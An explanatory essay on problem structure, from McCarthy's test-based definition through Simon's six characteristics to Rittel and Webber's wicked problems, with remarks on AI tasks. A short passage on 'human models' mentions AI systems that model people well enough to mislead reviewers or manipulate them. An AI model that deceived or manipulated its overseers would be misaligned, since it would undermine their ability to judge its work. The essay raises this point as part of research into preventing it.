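# Well-structured, ill-structured and wicked problems, and which tasks AI could do without modelling people

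## What are well-structured, ill-structured and wicked problems?

Well-structured, ill-structured and wicked problems differ in how much people can settle before they start solving them. A sudoku is well-structured because its rules are complete and anyone can tell whether a finished grid is right. Designing a house is ill-structured because the architect and the client work out much of what they want while the drawings are under way. Deciding where a freeway should run is wicked, in the technical sense, because the people it affects disagree about what the problem is and who may judge the answer. The terms developed in early AI research and city planning between the 1950s and 1973. The distinction still matters for AI because a computer can check a sudoku unaided, but nobody has found an equally definitive check for a house or a freeway.

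### Problems, tests and problem spaces

A problem is a gap between the present situation and a desired one, together with a standard for judging whether the gap has closed. This standard, called the success criterion, is used to judge whether a proposed solution is good enough, correct or better than another.

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed in it. The solver has to fill the other cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. This success criterion is a definite test, meaning that people fix it in advance and a machine can apply it to any proposed solution without asking anyone. A short program can check the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirm that the printed digits are still in place. Many success criteria are not definite tests. A cook may aim for the guests to enjoy the meal, for example, but somebody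 has to ask the guests whether they did.

The problem space is the set of states that a solver can represent, with the moves that lead from one to another. For the sudoku, a state is a partly filled grid, and a move writes a digit into an empty cell or erases one. A solver can know this description of the whole space before filling in any cells, even though a puzzle with 30 printed digits leaves 51 cells empty and more than 10^48 ways to fill them. The space also depends on the solver. Someone who pencils candidate digits into the corners of the cells works with a richer set of states than someone who writes only final digits, although the test is the same for both.

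### The three kinds of problem

The standard account of well-structured problems comes from *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Simon listed six characteristics, beginning with a definite test for proposed solutions and a problem space that can represent every state the solver might reach or consider. A problem is well-structured to the extent that it has these characteristics, and the sudoku is about as well-structured as a problem can be.

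An ill-structured problem lacks one or more of those characteristics, so the solver adds goals, constraints or options while working on it. Simon noted that people usually define the category only by what it is not, and credited the psychologist Walter Reitman with the first extensive discussion of what Reitman called "ill defined problems". Simon's main example is an architect who may start with little more than a family size and a budget, and may at any point think of a material or a kind of roof that was not among the options before. A problem can be ill-structured even if it is carefully explained, because a client can write a long, detailed brief and still leave most of the house undecided.

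The term "wicked problem" comes from planning. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), first presented in December 1969, Rittel and Webber argued that science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, which have a clear aim and a recognisable solution, but that problems of social policy are "wicked". A wicked problem is a planning problem with no definitive formulation, no final test and no agreed judge, and the paper lists ten properties that distinguish one. In the freeway case, a commuter wants a shorter drive and a family on the proposed line wants to keep its house. Both are stakeholders, meaning people who are affected by a solution or entitled to judge it. The planner cannot work out from traffic measurements how much one should give up for the other. Rittel and Webber concluded that a policy cannot be correct or false in any meaningful sense, and that in a pluralistic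 society nobody can point to an indisputable public good.

### The early definition: a problem with a test

The idea that a test defines a problem is older than either of the 1973 papers. McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, counted a problem as well-defined when it comes with "a test which can be applied to a proposed solution". The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. For an incorrect solution, McCarthy allowed a stricter version, in which the test must report the failure, and a weaker one, in which it may run forever without an answer. For example, if the task is to find a computer program that eventually stops, and the test is to run it, a program that stops will pass, but the tester will never be able to declare that one that runs forever has failed. A definite test, which returns a verdict on every proposed solution,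 corresponds to the stricter version.

The mathematics is brief. A Turing machine is the standard idealisation of a computer, and mathematicians can number all the possible ones. Write f_m(n) for the output of machine number m on the input n, and leave it undefined where the machine never stops. A problem is then a pair of numbers (m, r), and to solve it is to find a number g(m, r) such that

f_m(g(m, r)) = r.

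For a sudoku, m is the number that identifies the checking program, r is the output that means "yes", and g(m, r) is a correctly filled grid, written as one long number. The title refers to inverting a function because the solver starts from the output "yes" and looks for a grid that produces it.

McCarthy showed that a machine can always find a solution if one exists. It tries the candidates in order. The test may never finish on some of them, so the machine gives each candidate a limited number of steps and returns later with a larger limit, which keeps any one candidate from blocking the rest. If there is no solution, the machine searches forever, and no general procedure can determine beforehand whether one exists. The method is also far too slow to be practical. McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays. Much of the paper is about finding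 a better method. McCarthy noted that blind search has no measure of partial success, so the searcher cannot tell when an answer is close, a weakness that matters well beyond mathematics.

McCarthy (1982), in *Commentary on "The Inversion ..."*, dated the original draft to the summer of 1952 and recalled that the idea had not seemed promising even then. The commentary adds that a method which works backwards from the test uses neither common-sense knowledge nor facts about the particular subject. This severely limits its speed, but it also means that the test alone specifies what the solver has to find.

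*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which McCarthy wrote in 1955 with Marvin Minsky and two colleagues, includes a version of the definition, in which a problem is well-defined if an answer can be tested mechanically. Minsky (1961) adopted the definition in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the young field, citing McCarthy's paper. In his wording, each problem comes with "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". The experiments he reviewed dealt mostly with such problems, chiefly theorem proving and games with precise rules.

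These definitions cover less than Simon's because they concern only the test. A person can have a flawless test and still have no idea which intermediate states or moves would be useful. McCarthy acknowledged near the end of the 1956 paper that "not every worthwhile problem is well-defined". His example is a problem with more or less satisfactory answers, where nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved.

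### Structure and difficulty

A well-structured problem can still be very hard to solve. Minsky remarked that in one sense all well-defined problems are trivial, since a blind search through every possibility will eventually find any solution that exists. But the search can be too long to carry out. By Minsky's figures, searching all the paths through a game of checkers involves some 10^40 choices of move, and chess some 10^120. Even a very fast computer made from every particle in the galaxy could not complete the chess search in a practical amount of time.

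Factoring large numbers shows the gap between finding and checking more clearly than chess does, because checking takes almost no work. The task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given number, and the widely used encryption scheme RSA relies on this being hard. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two factors of a 270-digit challenge number, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and the computation then took ten days and about 30 processor-years. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two 135-digit factors, which a laptop does at once. The 2,048-bit version of the problem has the same test and a problem space of the same form, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considered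 it still out of reach of conventional computers.

As of December 2026, nobody had settled whether such gaps are unavoidable. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates the question with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of that size. The general question, known as the P versus NP problem, is roughly whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

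A problem's difficulty also changes as methods improve, while the test for a correct answer stays the same. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), published at the end of November 2026, describes how an AI discovered a much faster quantum algorithm for two problems that underlie recent encryption standards. Cryptographers had chosen these problems because they seemed hard even for quantum computers. Both require the solver to recover hidden numbers from equations that contain small errors, and checking a candidate answer is as easy as before. The algorithm is not yet practical, and nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run it. Even so, experts' estimate of the problems' difficulty shifted considerably in a few days, although the structure of the problems did not change.

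For Simon, whether a problem is well structured depends partly on computing power. One of the six characteristics requires that the basic steps, such as applying the test, take only a practicable amount of computation. Factoring meets that requirement however long the search for the factors takes, because the test is multiplication, which takes little computation.

Writing a letter of condolence takes no enormous search or special machinery. Most literate adults can write one in half an hour, and many will do it decently. But there is no definite test of whether the letter succeeds. A program can count the words and catch a misspelt name, yet a letter can pass every such check and still hurt the person who opens it. Whether it consoles depends on the reader, on what the dead person meant to them, and perhaps on an old quarrel that the writer has forgotten.

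People can often say which of two drafts is better, but Minsky found that a device that picks the better of any two attempts cannot by itself make a problem well-defined, because knowing which attempt is better does not define a goal. If the device's choices are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, we can at least speak of progress and tell a machine to do its best within a time limit. For the letter, though, somebody still has to compare the drafts, or build a device that compares them as the bereaved reader would.

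### Human models

Such a device would be a human model, which is a part of an AI system that represents human preferences, approval, thought or behaviour, whether engineers built it in or the system learned it from data. A system without human models is one designed and trained to have as little of this information as possible. The term comes from the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Their *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) says that an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from text and video made by people. Claude is the second kind of system. Factoring needs no information about people, but the system that factored RSA-896 had plenty of it, so the fact that a task has a definite test does not show what kind of system will carry it out.

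Some researchers want systems without human models because a system with little information about people is less able to mislead them. If the system has no representation of what reviewers approve of, a design that looks good to them is better evidence that the design is good. Manipulating people is also harder without a working model of their psychology.

Whether a system can do without human models depends on the kind of problem. A sudoku solver needs only the rules. If the task is to compose a sudoku that people will enjoy, a program can still verify that the puzzle has exactly one solution, but a system without human models has no access to the other criterion, enjoyment, because it exists only in people's judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this consequence. They hold that either people or other systems without human models must first turn the useful task into a well-specified one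 that does not depend on humans.

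## Why did Herbert Simon deny a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems?

Kumar and Garrabrant separate specifying a task from solving it, but Simon thought that one machine could do both. Critics of early AI held that the real work lay in giving a problem its structure, and that people had done this before the program started. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* argues against them that problems lie on a continuum, with no real boundary between the well-structured and the ill-structured, and that computers need no new kind of process to deal with the ill-structured end. The paper supports the first claim much better than the second.

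### The six characteristics

Simon thought a formal definition of a well-structured problem was impossible, and instead collected the requirements that people had proposed at one time or another:

1. There is a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver may reach or think about on the way.
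3. A problem space can also represent the moves, both the legal ones and those that the solver might merely consider.
4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem fits into one or more problem spaces.
5. If the solver has to act on the outside world, the problem space predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this holds in practice. The basic steps take a practicable amount of computation, and the solver can find the information it needs with a practicable amount of search.

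The word "practicable" makes the items on Simon's list depend on who is solving the problem. In tic-tac-toe there are at most 362,880 orders in which the players can fill the board, so a computer can follow every line of play to its end and find the best move. A child with a pencil can't check them all and has to use rules of thumb. The board and the rules are the same for both, but by Simon's standard the computer has the better-structured problem. Simon wanted the definition to work this way because every actual solver has limits. He thought problems look definite largely because we describe them as they would appear to a solver with unlimited computing power, and forget those limits.

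Simon used the General Problem Solver (GPS) as his standard, a program he developed with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw from the late 1950s. To start, GPS needs a test for the goal, a vocabulary for describing states, operators that change one state into another, a list of differences to look for, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. It then compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference and looks up an operator to reduce it. This method is called means-ends analysis. A trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a short guide to the program, ends with GPS turning "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS finds that the left-hand parts differ, applies a rule that swaps two terms, compares again and finds the expressions identical.

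Any problem that someone has prepared for GPS looks well-structured, because the program's five inputs closely match the first four characteristics. Simon then asked which problems already come in that form, starting with the two that seemed most likely to.

### Theorem proving and chess

Finding a proof in formal logic has a definite test, because a program can check each step of the proof. It less clearly has the other characteristics of a well-structured problem. If the problem space contains only grammatical formulas, the solver cannot consider an ungrammatical one. A person looking for a proof may also work backwards from an unproved formula, which is useful to consider but is not a legal inference.

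The fourth characteristic causes the most trouble, because a solver may use knowledge that the original space cannot express. In a familiar puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the solver must try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. There are a huge number of possible placements to search. But every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the covering is impossible. The rules for placing dominoes do not mention colour, so a solver that works only with placements will never find this argument.

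The theorem provers of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems, and Simon remarked that what people call ingenuity generally means going outside the problem space the solver was given. He saw nothing specifically human in this, and some programs had already used analogies between proofs or reasoned about a logic from outside it. But if "well-structured" means that all the solver's resources are specified in advance, then discovering a proof is an ill-structured problem for some solvers. Checking the proof gives the same result however the solver found it.

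In chess, even the test becomes approximate. The best move is well defined in principle, since anyone with unlimited computing power could work back from every possible ending. A chess program of Simon's day instead scored positions and looked for the move that led to the highest score. It was playing an approximate game in which winning means getting a high score, and a move with the highest score can still lose the real game. Moves on the real board also cannot be taken back, and the opponent's replies bring information that the program did not have when it calculated. Simon called chess well structured "in the small", because choosing a single move by its score is a well-structured problem, but ill structured "in the large", because the player has to redefine the problem repeatedly over a whole game.

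Simon concluded from these two cases that well-structured problems do not exist until someone has formalised an ill-structured one, though he admitted that this was a slight exaggeration. His conclusion comes close to granting the critics' point. He and Newell had already argued in an earlier book that if structuring were all the work, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem. Someone who has learned the rules of sudoku still has to work at the tenth grid. The argument is sound, but it shows only that solving takes effort too. Simon agreed that much of the effort goes into structuring, and the rest of the paper is about how a machine might do that part.

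### The house and the fugue

Designing a house meets none of the first five characteristics at the outset, unless the architect uses a standard plan. The architect starts with no criterion for judging the finished design, let alone one that a machine could apply. The problem space would have to include forms such as geodesic domes and A-frames, and materials such as camel hides and ice, all of which Simon noted people have used. Drawings and models predict the building only roughly. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and nobody foresaw that New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building. As for the sixth characteristic, some of what the architect knows comes to mind only late in the work, almost by accident.

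According to Simon, the architect multiplies the client's budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a limit. After the architect and client talk further, the goals are still largely unspecified.

Simon took his account of what happens next from Reitman, who had studied a composer at work. Around 1960, Reitman and Marta Sánchez, a Chilean pianist who taught at the same institute in Pittsburgh, recorded someone thinking aloud while writing a fugue at the piano. A fugue is a piece in which several melodic lines take up and imitate one theme. Bell (2020), in *On fugues and functionalism*, describes the 150-page transcript, which covers at least five sessions. Early on, the composer tries a syncopated melody against the theme and drops it at once because it is too similar. The composer also wants lines that suit the piano, although nobody had required this.

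Reitman called this "constraint proliferation". The composer started with one main constraint, that the result should be a fugue, which Reitman called an open constraint because it was incompletely specified. The others arose along the way, and some combined a general rule with a choice the composer had already made. In counterpoint, for example, a second melody should be distinct from the theme, but what this rules out depends on the theme.

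Reitman first tried to explain the composer's behaviour with GPS, but the early versions could not account for important parts of it, so he developed a new program, Argus. According to Bell's *Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard* (2021), Reitman built into Argus the assumption that other ideas will interrupt work on a problem. Simon followed Reitman's analysis closely but kept GPS and attached a memory to it. Argus owed a good deal to GPS, and both designs let remembered ideas interrupt the work. But Reitman thought the fugue required a different framework, while Simon cited the same study in a paper arguing that AI needed nothing qualitatively new.

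### How the retrieval mechanism works

Reitman compared composing to grammar. A sentence breaks down into a subject and a predicate, and a fugue into an exposition, a development and a conclusion. Simon broke the house down in the same way, into a floor plan and a structure. He then divided the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electrical systems. Each part is a smaller problem, and the architect recalls what is needed to work on it.

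The proposed machine has two main components. One is a problem solver like GPS, which works on the goals, constraints and options currently in the immediate problem space. The other, which Simon called a "noticing and evoking mechanism", recognises familiar features in the present state of the design, including drawings and models, and fetches related information from long-term memory. Simon suggested that this mechanism could consist of productions, which are rules that pair a condition with an action. For example, one rule might make the machine fetch the standard indoor temperature when the design includes a heating system but no indoor temperature.

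Suppose that the work has reached the heating. The mechanism recognises the topic and fetches three facts, which in Simon's example are that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit, that the lowest outdoor temperature to expect is −5, and that each square foot of sheathing loses k BTU of heat per hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside. (A BTU is the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit.) It also fetches some fuels and ways of distributing heat. The problem solver now has an ordinary calculation to do. For an outer surface of A square feet, the heat loss on the coldest night is

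Q = kA(70 − (−5)) = 75kA.

If k is 0.1 and A is 3,000, the house loses 22,500 BTU an hour, and any heating system that delivers less fails the test. This calculation turns a vague task into a well-structured one. But choosing a boiler adds a new feature to the design. The boiler may need a flue, in which case the solver has to return to the design of the roof.

Simon argued that the solver would gain nothing by gathering everything relevant at the start and then working in a fixed problem space. The solver is serial, meaning it handles only a few items at a time, so almost everything in a large memory is irrelevant at any given moment. The solver would still have to find the right facts when it needed them. To an observer, its attention would still move from one part of the memory to another, and the problem would still appear to change as the work went on.

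### Conflicts between the parts

Simon conceded that this way of working causes mistakes. If an architect chooses the boiler in March and enlarges the living-room windows in May, the house may lose more heat than the boiler can replace, and nothing ensures that anyone will remember the earlier calculation. The finished design can pass every test the architect thinks of at the end and still violate a requirement that it met earlier, or one that the architect never considered.

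An architect's training reduces the danger. Architects learn to divide the house into parts that affect one another as little as possible, and to settle matters such as the general style early, so that they constrain everything that follows. Simon pointed out that the order of work then affects the result: an architect who designs the façade first will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Two architects could therefore produce different designs from the same brief and handbooks, and the mechanism gives the client no way to judge which is better.

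Large organisations handle such conflicts more formally. Simon quoted a 1923 article by Sir Oswyn Murray on how the British navy designed a battleship. The naval leadership first states in general terms what speed, range, guns and armour it wants. The Director of Naval Construction prepares several rough schemes with sizes and costs, and the leadership settles the general lines of the ship. The constructors then draw the hull, the engineers place the machinery and the ordnance department positions the guns. Specialists in areas such as torpedoes, signals and navigation follow, and some fourteen departments take part in the final arrangements. Simon treated the departments as a long-term memory divided among people, and consulting one as a form of retrieval. Each department's task was fairly well structured, but the process as a whole had none of the six characteristics of a well-structured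 problem.

Murray thought the hardest stage was the late one, when the requirements turn out to overlap and the departments cannot all have what they want within the limits. The departments meet at round-table conferences and agree on the compromises that will "least impair the value of the ship". Simon described this as a search for modifications, or a decision to sacrifice some criteria for others. Retrieval can bring up both criteria, but the account does not cover how the conference decides how much speed to give up for an inch of armour. The navy has a Board with the authority to approve the result, whereas a city often has no such body that everyone accepts. Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) has a separate chapter on social planning.

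Simon's last new example is a robot that moves about in a real environment. Its internal picture of the world is always inexact, because it has to leave out most of the detail and because predicting the effects of its actions perfectly would require perfect knowledge of the laws of nature. The robot therefore keeps receiving information that its picture lacks. Simon treated this information like the architect's memories. Each new fact revises the problem space, so the robot always has a well-structured problem, but the problem changes slightly from moment to moment. A revision counts as feedback if it is short-lived and as learning if it lasts. However, the sensors correct only the robot's picture of the world. They can detect that a door is locked, but not whether anyone wanted it opened, which is a question about the robot's assignment.

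### Is the size of the memory the only difference?

Simon concluded from these examples that any problem will appear ill-structured to a serial solver that draws on a very large memory, or on an outside world that keeps supplying information. The two kinds of problem may differ in "nothing other than the size of the knowledge base". If so, methods that work in large, apparently well-structured domains should carry over to ill-structured ones. He thought AI researchers had been moving in this direction for fifteen years without noticing. The chess program he wrote with Newell and Shaw in the 1950s had separate routines for goals such as controlling the centre and protecting the king, and features on the board triggered the relevant one.

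Simon wrote that a chess program's problem appears just as ill structured as the architect's or the robot's, and "for exactly the same reasons". This is hard to accept, because chess and house design meet different parts of a later definition. Lynch, Ashley and colleagues (2009), in *Concepts, structures, and goals*, call a problem ill-defined when its essential concepts, relations or criteria are underspecified, open-textured or intractable, so that the solver has to recharacterise them. (A term is open-textured when its meaning does not settle every new case, as with "a comfortable room".) In chess the criterion is intractable. Checkmate means the same thing throughout the game, and with enough computing power chess could be solved like a very large game of tic-tac-toe. The criterion for the house is underspecified, and a faster computer would not help the architect find out whether this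 family wants an open kitchen. Simon's definition puts both problems on one scale because it measures structure relative to the solver's power. That scale is useful for describing how a solver works, but it does not distinguish a standard that takes too much computation to apply from one that nobody has set yet.

Newell's approach has a similar gap. In a 1969 paper he characterised ill-structured problems as those for which only weak methods are available. A weak method works on many kinds of problem because it uses little knowledge about any of them. Hill-climbing, for example, repeatedly moves from the present state to the best neighbouring one. *A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) observed that such methods occur throughout AI systems and suggested that they may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. Simon left open whether the methods for ill-structured problems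 would turn out weak or strong. But although hill-climbing and means-ends analysis can work without knowledge of how to reach a goal, hill-climbing still needs a measure of which neighbouring state is better, and means-ends analysis needs a goal to compare with the present state.

*Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* (Dorst, 2006) contains the most direct criticism of Simon's paper. Dorst argues that two things can differ even when the boundary between them is vague. Some steps in design may be well-structured, but that doesn't mean all of them are. Dorst also objects to Simon's statement that the architect's problem "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one through retrieval from memory, because it only restates the assumption that people solve problems by making them well-structured. Each retrieval depends on what the designer remembers and how the designer has interpreted the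 situation so far, so different designers move in different directions, and there may never have been one knowable problem at the start.

The first objection is logically right, and it weakens the step from Simon's first claim to his second. The charge of mere assumption is a little harsh, because Simon plausibly describes how the conversion happens for the heating system. But he chose an example for which a handbook has the answer. Dorst reports two contrasting cases from the design theorist Armand Hatchuel, in which a group of friends either look for a good film in town or decide to have a party. The cinema listings give the options for the film. The party has no standard model, so the friends have to work out what kind of party they want and how they will decide. The memory Simon describes could suggest music, food and guests. It is less clear what it would retrieve to settle a disagreement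 between a friend who wants dancing and another who wants to talk.

Newell's later career also gives some reason to doubt Simon's optimism about method. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell focused increasingly on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept GPS and the other early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. This does not refute Simon, who accepted that building large memories might bring difficulties nobody could yet foresee.

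### The criteria already in the store

In the heating example, the −5 comes from weather records and k from measurements of the wall material, but the 70 is there because people find that temperature comfortable. Simon's machine stores all three in the same memory and fetches them with the same mechanism, so the comfort standard looks like one more technical fact. The mechanism explains how the standard gets from the handbook into the design, but not how anyone arrived at it. The same is true of most of what an architect has learned about bedrooms, kitchens and stairs, because earlier architects and clients had already worked out what people want from them.

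Now suppose that the memory is just as large but contains only physics, materials and weather. When the work reaches the heating, the mechanism fetches k and −5 and leaves the indoor temperature T blank:

Q = kA(T + 5).

The solver can design a correct heating system for any temperature T. It has no basis for choosing 70 over 40, and another million facts about insulation would not provide one. Here the formula at least shows that a value for T is missing, but often nothing shows that a standard is missing. If nothing in the memory connects bathrooms with privacy, the solver can put a large, street-facing window in the bathroom without detecting that it has overlooked anything, because the mechanism responds only to features it recognises. A system without human models therefore depends on what its memory contains, which the size of the knowledge base does not measure.

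Simon could reply that memory is only one of the three sources of new information his paper describes, and that instructions are another. The client can fill the blank by writing "70 degrees" in the brief, even if the machine has no stored knowledge about comfort. Simon mentions a program he had recently built with J. R. Hayes that translated problem instructions from ordinary language into a form suitable for a solver like GPS. Instructions work for requirements that people can foresee and state. But by Simon's own account, the goals of a house are still quite incompletely specified after all the talk between client and architect, and an architect without the usual memory would have to ask about far more.

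The third source is the outside world. A machine could show the client a model of the house, or build the house and record how often the family turns up the heating. It would then be learning what people want, and if it kept the results for the next house, it would have the beginnings of a model of people. Simon also observed that a solver tends to fit new information into the formats and concepts it already has, so it tends to keep its existing formulation of the problem. A machine with only physical concepts might record the family's behaviour as a pattern in the thermostat readings and miss that they were cold.

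Simon's best reply is probably that architects also had to get their criteria from teachers, clients, handbooks and the experience of living in houses. Someone who could reason perfectly but had learned nothing could not design a kitchen. Nor does a designer need to store every criterion in advance. The composer's rule about distinct melodies produced new, specific constraints once there was a theme to apply it to. If this is right, people don't solve ill-structured problems with a special faculty that machines must lack, which is most of what Simon set out to show. It also follows that a machine can structure the design of a house only if it can get enough information about the people who will live there from its memory, instructions or observations. Today's language models have a very large memory of this kind because they learn from human writing. It includes the 70-degree figure, which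 a system without human models would have to get from someone else.

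## What did Rittel and Webber mean by a wicked problem?

Horst Rittel, who taught design at Berkeley, and Melvin Webber, who taught city planning there, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that planners cannot work the way scientists and engineers do, because whoever states a planning problem has already made most of the decisions that people disagree about. The city planners they wrote about have thousands of clients, who want different things and mostly never asked for a plan, whereas Simon's architect has a client who can settle a question by saying "70 degrees".

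### The revolt against planners

Rittel and Webber were puzzled that the American public was attacking professionals in the courts, in the streets and in political campaigns, over school programmes, urban renewal, policing, welfare and highway routes. Professionals had, after all, paved the streets, piped clean water into nearly every building and all but eliminated the worst diseases. Part of the explanation was that the easier problems had been solved. Almost everyone had agreed that a city needs sewers, so the job was to build them cheaply, and efficiency was a fair measure of success. People disagreed about the remaining problems because solving them involved deciding who gains and who loses.

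Governments had tried to state their goals. A commission under President Eisenhower published *Goals for Americans* in 1960, several private bodies followed, and President Nixon later had a National Goals Research Staff. A budgeting system called PPBS required agencies to specify the outcomes they wanted. Rittel and Webber wrote that this was terribly difficult to do and rarely succeeded.

Systems analysis was in trouble too. It broke a large project into steps, beginning with "understand the problem" and ending with a tested solution. Rittel acknowledged in *On the Planning Crisis*, a lecture he gave in Karlsruhe in 1971, that it had worked well for the NASA missions and the big defence systems. But it had disappointed people who applied it to problems such as urban renewal, and thousands of aerospace analysts who had thought of themselves as generalists were losing their jobs.

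The word "wicked" was already in print by then. Churchman (1967), in *Wicked Problems*, a guest editorial for the journal *Management Science*, credited it to a recent seminar by Rittel. Raisio, Puustinen and Vartiainen (2018) call the editorial the first reference to wicked problems in the academic literature. The phrase may have been Churchman's own, since according to a later recollection of the seminar, he responded to Rittel's talk by saying that these sounded like wicked problems. The editorial describes wicked problems as social problems that are poorly formulated, with confusing information and many clients and decision-makers whose values conflict. Churchman joked that, judging by the discussion, problems that weren't wicked occurred only in "nursery school, academia and the like".

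Rittel and Webber contrasted wicked problems with tame ones, such as solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound and finding checkmate in five moves. They compared the word "wicked" to "malignant", to a vicious circle and to a tricky leprechaun, and did not mean that the problems were evil. They thought that people never solve a wicked problem and at best "re-solve" it over and over again.

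They gave ten distinguishing properties. McCall and Burge (2016), in *Untangling wicked problems*, complain that later writers have imposed readings on the theory that contradict one another and the original, so it is worth having the list in its own order:

1. Nobody can give a definitive formulation of the problem.
2. The problem has no stopping rule.
3. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false.
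4. There is no immediate test of a solution, and no ultimate one.
5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation", so every attempt counts.
6. Nobody can list all the potential solutions, or all the permissible moves.
7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique.
8. People can regard every wicked problem as a symptom of another problem.
9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
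10. The planner has no right to be wrong.

### Why nobody can write the problem down

Rittel and Webber argue most carefully for the first property, and Rittel explains the argument more clearly in his lecture. In his example, someone writes a problem on a sheet of paper, gives it to a competent person in a room and locks the door. If the problem is a quadratic equation, the person will eventually come out with the answer. But if it is whether a company should introduce a new product, the person will soon come out to ask what kind of product it is, which markets it is for and what it will do to the existing production lines.

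A longer sheet could answer the first questions, but the later ones depend on what the solver has decided in the meantime. Suppose the solver settles on five machines of a certain type. Somebody now has to find out whether the third floor can carry them, which nobody would have asked if the solver had decided to buy the product from a supplier. To put all the answers on the sheet beforehand, its writer would have to anticipate every possible solution, and could then solve the problem without help. Ten decisions with four options each produce 4^10 = 1,048,576 complete plans, and anticipating them all requires already knowing the options.

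Rittel and Webber used poverty as their example. If poverty means low income, the planner has to ask what causes low income. The cause may be a weak economy, a lack of skills or poor health. If it is a lack of skills, the planner needs information about schools and has to ask what is wrong with them. If it is poor health, the planner needs information about clinics instead. Each answer raises new questions, and a planner who has never thought of health as a cause has no reason to collect figures on clinics. Gathering information therefore can't be a separate step that comes before working out a solution.

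The argument is sound, but new questions come up in tame problems as well. Someone who wants to put a 7 in a corner of a sudoku has to ask whether the column already contains one. They can find that answer on the sheet, but a solver who needs to know the strength of the third floor has to go back to the building or ask somebody who knows. Simon's architect is in the same position, because the question of the flue comes up only after somebody has chosen the boiler.

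Rittel and Webber went further, saying that finding the problem is the same thing as finding the solution. If poor mental health services are part of the poverty problem, then "improve mental health services" is part of the solution. They admitted that this is trivial, and finding a problem does not always mean finding its solution. Geneticists identified the gene behind Huntington's disease in 1993 but had no cure for decades afterwards. Conversely, doctors treated malaria with cinchona bark for more than two centuries before anyone saw the parasite. A formulation does steer people towards some remedies and away from others, and most of what follows needs only this weaker claim.

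People blame street crime on too few police, too many police, bad laws, too many guns or a lack of opportunity, and each explanation implies a different remedy. Rittel and Webber thought that no procedure could pick the right explanation. Suppose a city hires more officers to reduce crime. Over the next few years arrests go up, and offences also go up, though slightly more slowly than the economy. Opponents say the plan failed. Its defenders can answer that crime would otherwise have risen faster, that it is too early to judge, or that the extra arrests were the aim.

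Rittel and Webber believed that science does not permit such manoeuvres, but it sometimes does. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They could check this by looking for the planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Planners are at a disadvantage because nobody can observe what would have happened in the same city without the extra officers.

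The claim that every wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of another is weaker. Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, and poverty of something else, so the planner must choose the level at which to intervene. At a high level the problem becomes too broad to act on, while success at a low level can do harm. Computerising an office, for instance, makes it cheaper to run but harder to reorganise later. The warning is fair, but almost any problem, wicked or not, can be traced further back. A burst water main may be a symptom of thirty years of low investment, but a repair crew still knows how to fix it.

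Rittel and Webber mostly asserted, rather than argued, that nobody can list all the potential solutions to a wicked problem, but their examples are effective. To reduce crime, a city could disarm its police, stop treating car theft as a crime, or give thieves free loot so that they have less reason to steal. No set of rules excludes these ideas. People who reject them do so because they consider them unrealistic or unacceptable, and others might disagree.

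### The optimisation model

An official can always make a list anyway, by declaring that there are three possible routes for the freeway and asking for the best. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run large operations, starts from a list of this kind. In symbols, the task is to

choose x from S so as to maximise M(x, z).

Here x is what the planner controls, such as the route, and z is what the planner doesn't, such as land prices. S is the set of routes that satisfy the constraints, and M is the measure of performance. Once somebody has supplied all this, a computer can search S for the best x. Rittel and Webber call setting up S and M the wicked part, and think it is probably more essential than the search. Rittel said more bluntly in the lecture that "OR starts once the wickedness is out of the problem".

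Suppose there are two routes. The northern one saves commuters 3,000 hours a day and destroys 200 homes, and the southern one saves 2,000 hours and destroys 50. If the planner decides that losing a home is as bad as losing w commuter-hours a day, the scores are

north: 3,000 − 200w
south: 2,000 − 50w.

The northern route is better if w is less than about 6.7, and the southern route is better if it is more. A computer can do the search almost instantly. The whole dispute is about what w should be, and better traffic counts will not settle that. S matters just as much, because the computer can recommend a tunnel or a railway only if someone has included it in S.

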